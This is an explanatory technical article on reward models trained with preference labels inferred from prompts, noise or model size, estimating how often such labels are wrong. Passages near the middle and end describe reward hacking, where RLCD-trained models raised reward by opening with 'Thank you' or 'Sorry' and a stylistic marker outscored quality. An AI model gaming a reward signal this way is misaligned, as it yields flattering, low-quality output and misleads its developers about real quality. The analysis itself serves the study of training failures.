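# Reward models trained on preference labels inferred from how responses were generated

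## What does it mean to label a preference pair by how it was generated?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models, because the score turns a vague aim such as "be helpful" into a quantity that a training algorithm can increase. Nobody knows the correct score for a single response, but people find it much easier to say which of two responses is better. Reward models therefore learn from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same request, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Usually a person or a model compares the two responses before marking them. Several methods skip the comparison and label one response better based on the prompt, the model or the amount of added noise that produced it.

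The Bradley-Terry model links pairs to scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to request $x$. The probability of preferring $y_c$ to $y_r$ is then a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

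$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A pair contributes a loss of about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. Training therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and the formula doesn't depend on where the label came from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss without a separate reward model. Its score for a response is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under the language model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before training.

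### One pair, two labels

A generation-based label is inferred from the record of how each response was produced. No person or model reads the two responses to choose the label, as one would for a judged label.

A label based on how the responses were generated can disagree with a reader's judgment of them. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) includes a few randomly selected pairs from its training data. In one, a user who has already heard some suggestions for nacho chips asks for more. One response is "What is your purpose?" The other is "You can have nacho chips and also nacho cheese chips." Any reader would prefer the second, even though it is dull. But the label marks the first as better, because a language model wrote it under an instruction to be helpful and wrote the other under an instruction to be unhelpful.

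Labels can also be unreliable when a judge reads both responses. For the same conversation, Yang and colleagues had LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, compare two further suggestions, sweet potato chips and cheese puffs. It gave them probabilities of 0.498 and 0.501 of being the better one, an almost even split. Generation-based labels appeal most when the available judge is weak and a strong one costs money. They require two ways of producing responses and a reason to think that one way is better, but no judge.

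### Labels from prompts

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) uses one model to write both responses in a pair, each from a different prompt. Both prompts contain the same conversation, which ends where the assistant should reply. To train for helpfulness, Yang and colleagues inserted "(giving a helpful response)" before the colon of the final "Assistant:" in the positive prompt and "(giving an unhelpful response)" in the same place in the negative one. They labeled the response to the positive prompt as the chosen one. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 such pairs of phrases, such as "thoughtful" and "thoughtless", and picked one pair at random each time. They also put the opposite description on the assistant's earlier turns to sharpen the contrast. The helpfulness and harmlessness tasks each used slightly over 40,000 conversations.

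Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted attribute, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. The second rule is needed because any other difference between the prompts can carry over into the responses and consistently match the label. They thought this rule often deserved more attention than the first, since their models responded to even small hints.

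The label is right on average if the inserted phrase changes the quality of the response as intended more often than randomness in sampling reverses the effect. The phrase often works. For example, when asked whether a turkey needs thawing before it goes into the deep fryer, LLaMA-7B answered "You should." under the positive prompt and "Umm... no." under the negative one. But the nacho pair shows that an untuned model of that size can also reply with a non sequitur when told to help and with a passable answer when told not to, which makes the label wrong.

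In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) also used prompts, but they never asked for a bad answer. They gave a language model an instruction and kept its ordinary reply as the chosen response. They then asked the model to write a modified instruction, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and a good answer to it. They used that answer as the rejected response to the original instruction, assuming that a good answer to a different question is a poor answer to this one. The rejected response can still be fluent, well organised and on topic, so the crude signs of a deliberately bad answer should be rarer.

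This method can mislabel a pair. Suppose a user asks how many days lie between 3 March and 10 April, and the ordinary reply miscounts and gives 37. The modified instruction asks for the same interval in days and weeks, and the reply to it is "38 days, or five weeks and three days". This reply also answers the original question better, but it is labelled "rejected". This is a real risk in the data Wang and colleagues used, 20,582 instructions that a model had classed as reasoning problems, because the ordinary reply to such a problem may be wrong.

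They used their pairs to train a judge, a language model that reads two responses, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. The judge can then serve as a reward model for pairs. For each training pair, they sampled 15 judgments from the current version of the judge and kept a random one that agreed with the generation-based label. If none agreed, they dropped the pair. This removes some bad labels, but the check is lenient. If a judge agrees with a wrong label only 10% of the time and its 15 judgments are independent, the probability that at least one agrees and the pair is kept is $1 - 0.9^{15}$, or about 79%.

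### Labels from added noise

The idea predates its use on chatbots. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, wanted simulated robots and game-playing programs to outperform the demonstrations they learned from. Their method, D-REX, makes its own ranking by spoiling a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation:

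1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Fix a series of noise levels. At level $\epsilon$ the policy takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its own action otherwise.
3. Run the policy several times at each level. Brown and colleagues used 20 levels with 5 runs each for the simulated robots, and 5 levels with 20 runs each for Atari games.
4. For any two runs from different levels, mark the less noisy one as chosen.
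5. Train a reward model with the pairwise loss given above, where the score of a run is the sum of the scores of the states it passes through.

The only requirements are that the copied policy clearly beats random play and that more noise makes it worse on average. Brown and colleagues derived how much worse in a simplified setting. Suppose the copied policy picks the best action with the same probability $\beta$ in every state, states are independent, and there are many actions to choose from. A run of $T$ steps at noise level $\epsilon$ then contains, on average,

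$$T\big(1 - \beta(1-\epsilon)\big)$$

suboptimal actions. With $T = 1000$ and $\beta = 0.6$, that makes 550 at a noise level of 0.25 and 700 at 0.5. Single runs scatter around these averages by about 16 actions, so a pair drawn from these two levels almost never comes out in the wrong order. Neighbouring levels are another matter. At 0.25 and 0.30 the averages are 550 and 580, and the noisier run makes fewer bad moves in roughly 9% of pairs. The label is no less true on average there, but the two processes are closer together and luck decides more of the pairs.

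Real tasks add a further source of error, because a run with fewer bad moves can still get a worse result. In the Atari game Seaquest, where collisions with enemies hurt performance, a run with little noise can hit an enemy early while a noisier run escapes. D-REX still labels the first run as better. When Brown and colleagues plotted average performance against noise, it fell almost steadily to the level of random play. This supports the assumption that more noise makes performance worse on average, but many individual pairs could still be mislabeled.

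### Labels from the strength of the model

A language model does not need artificial noise to get worse, since developers can use a smaller one. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, built their system ALMoST on a rule of thumb with three parts: a larger model beats a smaller one, more example dialogues in the prompt beat fewer, and better example dialogues beat worse ones. They took the first two parts from earlier findings about which responses people preferred. For each of 10,000 requests they collected a response from five set-ups of LLaMA, ranked in advance from best to worst:

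| Rank | Model size (parameters) | Example dialogues in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 billion | 3, written by Kim and colleagues to be more faithful and longer |
| 2 | 30 billion | 5, from an existing "helpful, honest, harmless" set |
| 3 | 13 billion | 3, from the same set |
| 4 | 7 billion | 3, from the same set |
| 5 | 7 billion | 1, from the same set |

The top two rows show that the parts of the rule can conflict. The first set-up has fewer examples than the second, but it ranks higher because the people who wrote them judged its examples to be better.

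Kim and colleagues say their assumptions are "often wrong" for individual pairs, since any model sometimes produces a failed generation. The 30-billion model may break off after a few words while the 7-billion model gives a full answer, and the rule still ranks the fragment first. These errors made the reward model's training unstable, so they added two filters. The first discards responses with stock phrases such as "I don't know", and keeps a pair only if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one or at least not unusually short for that request. The second uses a separate reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and keeps a pair only if this model ranks the two responses the same way as the rule. Five ranked responses allow ten pairs per request, so 10,000 requests allow up to 100,000 pairs, but the final training set held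 13,000. Strictly speaking, ALMoST's labels are therefore a hybrid, since each label comes from how the responses were generated, but whether the pair is kept also depends on a model that evaluates both responses.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) label pairs by which model wrote each response, with no judge to veto the label. They started from the data recipe of Tülu 3, an open family of language models. In that recipe, many strong models answer some 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scores the answers, at a cost of around $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but removed the strong models and the judge. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, wrote every chosen response, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every rejected one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained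 on these pairs with DPO matched the model trained on the judged data.

The name refers to Geng and colleagues' hypothesis that the difference in quality within a pair, the "delta", can teach a model something even when both responses are worse than what it already writes. Labeling the pairs by model size assumes only that the larger of two models from the same family answers better on average. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller model will sometimes give the better response, though GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on about four in five pairs.

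The assumption is safer for some kinds of request than for others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 77.7% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 66.2%. On PopQA, which asks for facts about often obscure subjects, they scored 15.7% and 15.4%. Unless the two models answer almost exactly the same PopQA questions correctly, the smaller one must be right on nearly half of the questions that only one of them gets right. A label based on size is therefore little better than chance at identifying the correct answer to such a question.

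### Olmo 3

This kind of labelling has moved from experiments into the training of complete systems, such as Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the models along with their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of preference data, both for DPO.

The set for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, covers 200,000 prompts and uses delta learning throughout. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response, and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote every rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues chose this wide gap because imitating the larger model's reasoning had stopped helping and they wanted the largest contrast they could get. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and for statements about which model was speaking, but left the rejected ones alone because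 they thought a bad rejected response might be useful. They also did without a judge for a practical reason, since a judging pipeline needs a varied pool of models to choose between and few openly available models showed their reasoning.

The set for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, covers about 260,000 prompts and mixes sources. One part repeats the pairing of Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, with the written reasoning switched off. In another part, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of models. To make this part resemble the first, Ettinger and colleagues made sure that weak models always contributed responses, and took the worst-scoring response as the rejected one. A smaller part has 10,000 prompts and consists of longer conversations in which the two versions differ only in the last turn. The chosen last turn came from either GPT-4o, paired with a rejected turn from the older GPT-3.5,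 or Qwen3 32B, paired with one from Qwen3 0.6B.

### Error rate, random error and systematic error

The label error rate is the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the rejected response is the better one. Take the five helpfulness pairs that Yang and colleagues printed for LLaMA-7B. On a plain reading, the labels are right for the pairs about the turkey, selling art online, and the plot of a film, and wrong for the pair about nachos. In the fifth pair, the user has just said thanks for an explanation of pi, and both responses give another explanation the user didn't want, so it counts as a tie. The error rate is therefore one in four, or 25%. Five pairs are too few to estimate the rate for the whole data set, and another reader might judge the pi pair differently. Every measured rate depends on who decides which response is better and what counts as a tie.

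Two data sets with the same error rate can differ in which pairs are mislabeled. Errors are random if a pair's content doesn't affect its chance of being mislabeled, as when a faulty script swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in one record out of twenty, whatever the text. Systematic errors depend on features of the responses, such as their length, their tone or the model that wrote them.

Length is the clearest example in the Olmo 3 data. Larger models write longer responses, and before filtering, a fifth of the pairs from the two Qwen models had a chosen response at least 564 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the rejected one. The label can still be right when the extra text helps. But if a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the small model replies "Canberra" while the large one adds several paragraphs on the city's history, the short reply is arguably better and the label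 is wrong. It will be wrong in the same direction for every request of that sort. The judged pairs had nearly the same imbalance, at 538 tokens, so reading both responses does not remove it. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the Instruct data.

Generation-based labels are more prone to systematic error than to random error. The record of which prompt or model produced a response is almost never wrong, but the label is wrong when the supposedly worse process produces the better response, which tends to happen more on some kinds of request than on others. The process also leaves recognizable patterns in the text. Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from their harmlessness prompts after noticing that models trained with RLCD quickly learned to raise the reward simply by beginning most responses with "Thank you"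 or "Sorry".

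## How often are these labels wrong?

Researchers have compared generation-based labels with the judgments of people, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and a reward model trained on human judgments. All of these judges make mistakes too, so the published figures only show how often the labels agree with a particular judge. Agreement ranges from 54% for labels from harmlessness prompts, barely above chance, to about 80% for labels from model size.

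### Labels from prompts

The conversations used in RLCD came from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic that also contains response pairs judged by people. Yang and colleagues kept those human judgments out of their main experiments and used them to check RLCD's labels. They trained a reward model on the human-judged pairs, starting from LLaMA-7B, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the response that RLCD had labeled "chosen". They ran the same check on RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which a language model writes both responses from the same ordinary prompt and then judges which is better.

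| Task | Model size (parameters) | RLCD labels correct | RLAIF labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 7 billion | 54% | 44% |
| Harmlessness | 30 billion | 60% | 46% |
| Helpfulness | 7 billion | 68% | 56% |
| Helpfulness | 30 billion | 74% | 66% |

Taken at face value, the table shows that 26% to 46% of RLCD's labels are wrong. RLAIF's labels are wrong more often in every row, but its pairs are also harder to label, because two responses to the same prompt tend to be close in quality. The table doesn't show how much of RLCD's lower error rate comes from better labeling and how much from easier pairs.

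The harmlessness figures are so low partly because the yardstick measures something slightly different from what the prompts ask for. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may not match the instructions given to the human annotators. If a user asks for a joke about lawyers, for example, the positive prompt might produce an apology and the negative prompt a mild joke. The label would be right that the apology is more harmless, but many people would prefer the joke. Random mistakes can't explain RLAIF's harmlessness figures, because a judge that guessed blindly would score 50%. LLaMA-7B scored 44%, so it must have leaned towards responses that the yardstick scored lower.

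Even perfect labels would not score 100% on this check, because human annotators disagree with each other. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites 63% agreement between annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on 43,835 human-judged helpfulness pairs from the same collection, and it agreed with people on only 71.8% of unseen pairs.

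Some prompt-based labels are much more reliable than others. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, generated pairs with RLCD's prompts and Llama 2 7B, then measured how strongly each pair reflected the difference between the prompts. They used the log density ratio, which is the logarithm of how much likelier a response is under one generating process than under another. Write $y_+$ and $y_-$ for the responses to the positive prompt $p_+$ and the negative prompt $p_-$, and $\pi$ for the model's probabilities. The score of a pair is the difference between two such ratios:

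$$R = \log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid p_+)}{\pi(y_+ \mid p_-)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid p_+)}{\pi(y_- \mid p_-)}$$

A high score means that the responses clearly reflect their prompts. On a set of safety-related requests, GPT-4 preferred the response to the positive prompt in 80% of the pairs that scored above 30, but in only 35% of those that scored between 0 and 10. Some of the other 65% may be ties rather than wrong labels, because GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10 and could rate both the same. Still, the label is a weak indicator of quality when the two prompts lead to similar text.

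Liu and colleagues also tested the score as a labeler, marking the response it favored as better. People agreed with these labels on 79.4% of pairs for the 7-billion-parameter model and 80.4% for the 13-billion one. When the same models were asked to say in words which response was better, people agreed only 56.8% and 60.6% of the time. So the models' probabilities contained information about quality that was missing from their stated judgments. The advantage disappeared on pairs from an existing data set, where the score matched human labels only 51.0% and 53.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because text from other sources differs in too many ways besides the attribute the prompts describe.

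### A Gaussian model of the errors

Yang and colleagues offer a simple model of when a prompt-based label is right. Suppose a single number measures the quality of a response. Responses to a given prompt have normally distributed quality, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for both prompts, and the positive prompt's average is higher by $\Delta\mu$. The difference in quality within a pair is then also normal, with mean $\Delta\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The label is right whenever that difference is positive, so

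$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two equally good prompts give 50%. Prompts three standard deviations apart give 98%.

The model also gives the accuracy for pairs of a particular difficulty. Take all pairs whose two responses differ in quality by exactly $d$, in either direction. The label is right if the difference is $+d$ and wrong if it is $-d$. Dividing the normal density at $+d$ by the density at $-d$ gives the odds of a correct label:

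$$\frac{\exp\!\big(-(d-\Delta\mu)^2/4\sigma^2\big)}{\exp\!\big(-(d+\Delta\mu)^2/4\sigma^2\big)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{d\,\Delta\mu}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The accuracy at gap $d$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-d\,\Delta\mu/\sigma^2)}$$

Yang and colleagues simulated 100 million pairs with $\sigma = 1$ and $\Delta\mu = 3$. Among pairs whose responses differed by at most 0.2, 57.4% of the labels were correct. The formula gives the same figure at $d = 0.1$, the middle of that range.

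They compared this with a simulated judge that reads two responses to the same prompt and misjudges the quality of each by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 1. This judge labels 75% of all pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of the close ones. They concluded that labels from strongly contrasting prompts could be more accurate than a noisy judge's even on difficult pairs, though such prompts would produce fewer difficult pairs. In the model, about 1% of pairs are that close when $\Delta\mu = 3$, compared with 11% when both responses come from the same prompt.

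RLCD's measured accuracies suggest that its real prompts were much less than three standard deviations apart. Solving the first formula for the separation gives $\Delta\mu/\sigma = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, and the second formula then gives the accuracy on close and distant pairs:

| RLCD labels | Measured accuracy | Implied $\Delta\mu/\sigma$ | Accuracy at a gap of $0.1\sigma$ | Accuracy at a gap of $2\sigma$ |
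|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7 billion | 54% | 0.14 | 50.4% | 57% |
| Harmlessness, 30 billion | 60% | 0.36 | 50.9% | 67% |
| Helpfulness, 7 billion | 68% | 0.66 | 51.7% | 79% |
| Helpfulness, 30 billion | 74% | 0.91 | 52.3% | 86% |

At these separations, the prompts' labels are less accurate than the simulated judge's on close pairs. But the real judge was weaker than the simulated one. If the simulated judge's noise is set to match the 66% that LLaMA-30B achieved on helpfulness, the prompts' labels are again more accurate on close pairs, but by less than one percentage point. The prompts' theoretical advantage on these pairs was therefore probably tiny in practice.

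The last column matters more for training, because a wrong label does little harm when the two responses are nearly equal in quality. According to the model, helpfulness labels from a 7-billion-parameter model are still wrong on 21% of pairs in which one response is two standard deviations better than the other.

Random errors in the yardstick pull the measured accuracy towards 50%, which makes the implied separation too small. The model also assumes that the prompts are equally far apart for every request. An accuracy of 68% could also arise if the labels were always right for 36% of requests and no better than chance for the rest. The errors would then be concentrated in certain kinds of request, and the average accuracy would not show this.

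The ratio $\Delta\mu/\sigma$ is Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of effect size. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* to check whether meeting a criterion makes a response better overall. For each request, they collect 20 responses. One judge scores how well each response meets a criterion such as "cite primary sources", and another scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. They keep the request only if the responses that meet the criterion score, on average, 0.5 to 2 standard deviations higher on overall quality than the others. Under the Gaussian model, a random response that meets the criterion would then be better than a random one that doesn't between 64% and 92% of the time.

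The study's pairs have judged labels, so it does not directly measure how often generation-based labels are wrong. But it tests an assumption that prompt-based labels also depend on, that a response with more of the requested attribute is better. This was often false for medical criteria. About 22,000 criteria yielded only 2,000 pairs, mainly because so many requests for more of an attribute did not produce a better response.

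### Labels from model strength and added noise

The model-size labels of Geng and colleagues have the highest measured accuracy of any raw generation-based labels, matching GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of pairs. In the Gaussian model, that corresponds to a separation of about 1.2 standard deviations. Prompt-based labels were tested with different requests, models and standards of correctness, so this result doesn't prove that model size is a better basis for labels than a prompt.

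Kim and colleagues tested whether their assumptions, which often fail for individual pairs, hold on average. They had GPT-4 compare each set-up's answers to 80 questions with those of Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model. GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 160 comparisons per set-up.

| Model size (parameters) | Example dialogues in the prompt | Wins | Ties | Losses |
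|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 3, written by Kim and colleagues | 77 | 13 | 70 |
| 30 billion | 5, from the existing set | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 13 billion | 3, from the existing set | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 7 billion | 3, from the existing set | 12 | 14 | 134 |
| 7 billion | 1, from the existing set | 12 | 15 | 133 |
| 7 billion | 3, written by Kim and colleagues | 52 | 14 | 94 |

The first five rows are the set-ups that produced ALMoST's training pairs, in their assumed order. The order holds at the top, but the two 7-billion-parameter set-ups are practically tied, so a label that ranks one above the other is probably right only about half the time.

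The last row shows a more serious failure. With better example dialogues, the 7-billion-parameter model did better against Alpaca than the 30-billion-parameter model with the older examples. Kim and colleagues did not use this set-up to make training pairs. If they had, and had ranked it by size alone, the typical label comparing these two set-ups would have been backwards. More pairs would not have helped, because the rule itself would have been wrong.

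The evidence for labels based on added noise is also about averages. Brown and colleagues supported their plots with a proof that, under their assumptions, each increase in noise will with high probability lower a policy's expected performance.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, looked more closely at how performance falls. They trained policies for five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, added noise, and ran each policy 20 times at each level. An S-shaped curve fitted average performance at noise level $\epsilon$ almost perfectly, explaining 99.6% of the variance on average:

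$$y_0 + \frac{c}{1+\exp\!\big(-k(\epsilon - x_0)\big)}$$

Here $c$ and $y_0$ set the range of performance, $x_0$ sets the midpoint of the fall and $k$ sets its steepness. The curve differed between tasks.

When performance follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases, some noise-based labels are far less reliable than others. Suppose performance falls from 1 to 0 with $x_0 = 0.5$ and $k = -10$, and single runs scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Between noise levels of 0.05 and 0.10, average performance drops by only 0.007, and the Gaussian formula gives an error rate of 48%. Between 0.475 and 0.525, average performance drops by 0.124, and the error rate is 19%. Both pairs differ by the same amount of noise, so the error rate depends on the task and on where the two levels lie along the curve.

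*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) gives a rough idea of how many errors this kind of training can tolerate. It introduced T-REX, the method D-REX uses to train its reward model. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX was fairly robust until about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order. All the error rates measured for RLCD are higher. The comparison is loose because the tests created errors by swapping runs next to each other in the true ranking. Those swaps mostly affected runs of similar quality, whereas generation-based labels can also be wrong about pairs that differ widely in quality.

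### Correcting for the judge's own mistakes

GPT-4o disagreed with 19.5% of the size-based labels, but some of those disagreements were surely its own mistakes. A simple correction is possible if the judge's mistakes are independent of the label's. Let $e$ be the label error rate, $q$ the judge's error rate and $a$ the rate at which they agree. With no ties, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

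$$a = (1-e)(1-q) + eq \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad e = \frac{1-q-a}{1-2q}$$

If the judge is wrong on 10% of pairs, an agreement of 0.805 implies a label error rate of $0.095/0.80$, or about 12%. A judge error rate near 10% is plausible for pairs with a clear contrast, since GPT-4 agreed with people on 87.4% of the pairs that Liu and colleagues generated. If the other 12.6% were all judge errors ($q = 0.126$), the label error rate would be about 9%.

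Geng and colleagues, however, cite an earlier estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time. Setting $q = 0.35$ gives

$$e = \frac{1 - 0.35 - 0.805}{1 - 0.70} = \frac{-0.155}{0.30} \approx -0.52$$

If the judge is wrong on 35% of pairs and its mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes, it would agree with even a perfect set of labels only 65% of the time. The observed agreement of 80.5% would require the labels to have a negative error rate, which is impossible, so at least one of these assumptions must be false.

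The value of $q$ is one likely source of error, because when a judge and a person disagree, the person is sometimes wrong. Banerjee and colleagues had two people and a language model judge the same 50 helpfulness comparisons. The two people agreed on 80%, and the model agreed with them on 72% and 76%. If the two people are equally reliable and everyone's mistakes are independent, each person is wrong about 11% of the time and the model about 19%, which is lower than the model's average disagreement of 26%. Fifty comparisons are too few for a precise estimate. The 65% estimate also comes from other pairs, and a judge should make fewer mistakes when the two responses differ more.

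The other likely fault is the assumption that the judge and the label make mistakes independently. If GPT-4o tends to favor longer answers and larger models tend to write them, the judge and the label will often make the same mistake, which counts as agreement. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that such overlap occurs, at least for labels based on their score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, people disagreed with 20.6% of those labels and GPT-4 disagreed with 22.6%. If the human answers are correct and the samples are comparable, GPT-4 and the score were both wrong on about 5.3% of pairs, compared with the 2.6% expected if their mistakes were independent. The correction would have put the label error rate at 13%, while people found 21%.

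Without assuming independence, the data give only a range. Let $s$ be the share of pairs on which the label and the judge are both wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$1 - a = e + q - 2s \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad e = 1 - a - q + 2s$$

The value of $s$ can be anything from zero to $q$, so if the judge is wrong on 10% of pairs, the error rate of Geng and colleagues' labels could be anywhere from 9.5% to 29.5%. Having people check a random sample of the pairs would narrow this range. Estimating the rate without a judge requires different assumptions about the errors.

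## What does a reward model learn from them?

With unlimited data, a reward model trained on generation-based labels learns to tell which process wrote a response. Its score becomes the log density ratio between the process that produced the chosen responses and the one that produced the rejected ones. This score measures quality only if the two processes' responses differ in nothing else.

The proof is short. Fix a request $x$. Let $p_+(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the process behind the chosen responses writes $y$, and let $p_-(y \mid x)$ be the same for the rejected ones. Suppose each pair holds one independent draw from each process. Two particular responses $a$ and $b$ then appear with $a$ marked as chosen with probability $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, and with $b$ marked as chosen with probability $p_+(b)\,p_-(a)$. The observed posterior, which is the probability that $a$ carries the label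 "chosen" given both texts, is therefore

$$\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)+p_+(b)\,p_-(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)} - \log\frac{p_+(b)}{p_-(b)}\right)$$

The loss on these two texts is smallest when the model's prediction equals this posterior. Under the Bradley-Terry model the prediction is $\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))$, so a single score function achieves the minimum for every pair at once:

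$$r(x,y) = \log p_+(y\mid x) - \log p_-(y\mid x) + c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ can take any value for each request, because it cancels within a pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this result and point out that the same ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the counterpart for DPO. The trained language model ends up proportional to

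$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy and $\beta$ is the constant in DPO's score.

The derivation doesn't include quality, which matters only through its effect on $p_+$ and $p_-$. In the Gaussian model of RLCD's labels, quality is the only thing that differs between the prompts, and the log density ratio is $\Delta\mu/\sigma^2$ times the quality, plus a constant. The ideal reward model therefore ranks every response correctly, even if the prompts are so similar that 46% of the labels are wrong.

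The real reward models did much worse than that. Yang and colleagues tested theirs on 2,000 human-judged pairs. The ones trained on LLaMA-7B's pairs agreed with people 64.4% of the time on helpfulness and 52.4% on harmlessness, and the ones trained on LLaMA-30B's pairs agreed 66.7% and 55.9% of the time. The helpfulness results are not far below the 71.8% that Kim and colleagues got by training on human judgments, but the harmlessness results are close to chance. Limited data may explain part of this, as may the mismatch between the prompts and the annotators' instructions. The prompts may also have changed something besides quality.

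### How a poor response can outscore a good one

Suppose a response is good with probability 0.7 under the positive prompt and 0.4 under the negative one. It also has a stylistic marker, such as opening with "Thank you", with probability 0.9 under the positive prompt and 0.2 under the negative one. The marker is independent of quality under each prompt, so the log density ratio is the sum of a term for quality and a term for the marker.

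| Feature | Probability under the positive prompt | Probability under the negative prompt | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.56 |
| Poor | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.69 |
| Marked | 0.9 | 0.2 | +1.50 |
| Unmarked | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.08 |

Being good rather than poor adds about 1.25 to the score, while having the marker adds about 3.58. The four kinds of response therefore score as follows:

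| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Good | +2.06 | −1.52 |
| Poor | +0.81 | −2.77 |

The reward model scores a poor response with the marker 2.33 points higher than a good response without it, which implies a 91% chance that the poor one is better. This probability exactly matches the labels in the data, where the poor response is labeled "chosen" in 91% of such pairs.

The label error rate is much lower than that. In 54% of pairs, one response is good and the other is poor. The good one is chosen in 42% of all pairs and the poor one in 12%, so the error rate is 12/54, or 22%. But the error rate alone does not determine what the reward model learns. If the marker were equally common under both prompts, 22% of these labels would still be wrong, but the marker's weight would be zero and every good response would outscore every poor one. The same would be true if the errors were random flips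 of correct labels. This is why Yang and colleagues' rule about wording the two prompts alike matters so much.

DPO has the same problem. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of a good response by 3.5 and the odds of a marked one by 36. Suppose half of a language model's responses are good and, independently, half are marked. After training, 78% are good and 97% are marked.

Models trained with RLCD show signs of this. In 10,000-word samples of replies to the harmlessness prompts, 22.9% of words were distinct for the untuned LLaMA-7B, compared with 11.0% after RLCD training on pairs from the same model. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to repetitive wording in refusals. On helpfulness, the RLCD model's replies averaged 118 tokens, compared with 34 for a model trained only to imitate responses to the same positive prompt. This difference suggests that maximising the reward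 can push a feature far beyond its usual level in the chosen responses, although length is not necessarily a mere marker here, since longer answers may well be more helpful.

### DLMA computes the score without training

Liu and colleagues used the score $R$, the difference between two log density ratios, in their method DLMA (direct large model alignment). One language model writes both responses, so $p_+$ and $p_-$ are its probabilities under the two prompts, and $R$ equals the difference between the rewards a perfectly trained reward model would give the responses. Computing $R$ requires no training, because the language model only has to evaluate each response under both prompts.

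DLMA can therefore help show how far knowing which prompt produced a response falls short of knowing which response is better. The posterior probability that the two responses came from the prompts as recorded is $\sigma(R)$. At $R = 30$, the probability that the prompts were the other way round is about 1 in 10 trillion. Yet GPT-4 preferred the response to the positive prompt in only 80% of the pairs above that score, which is short of near-certainty even allowing for ties.

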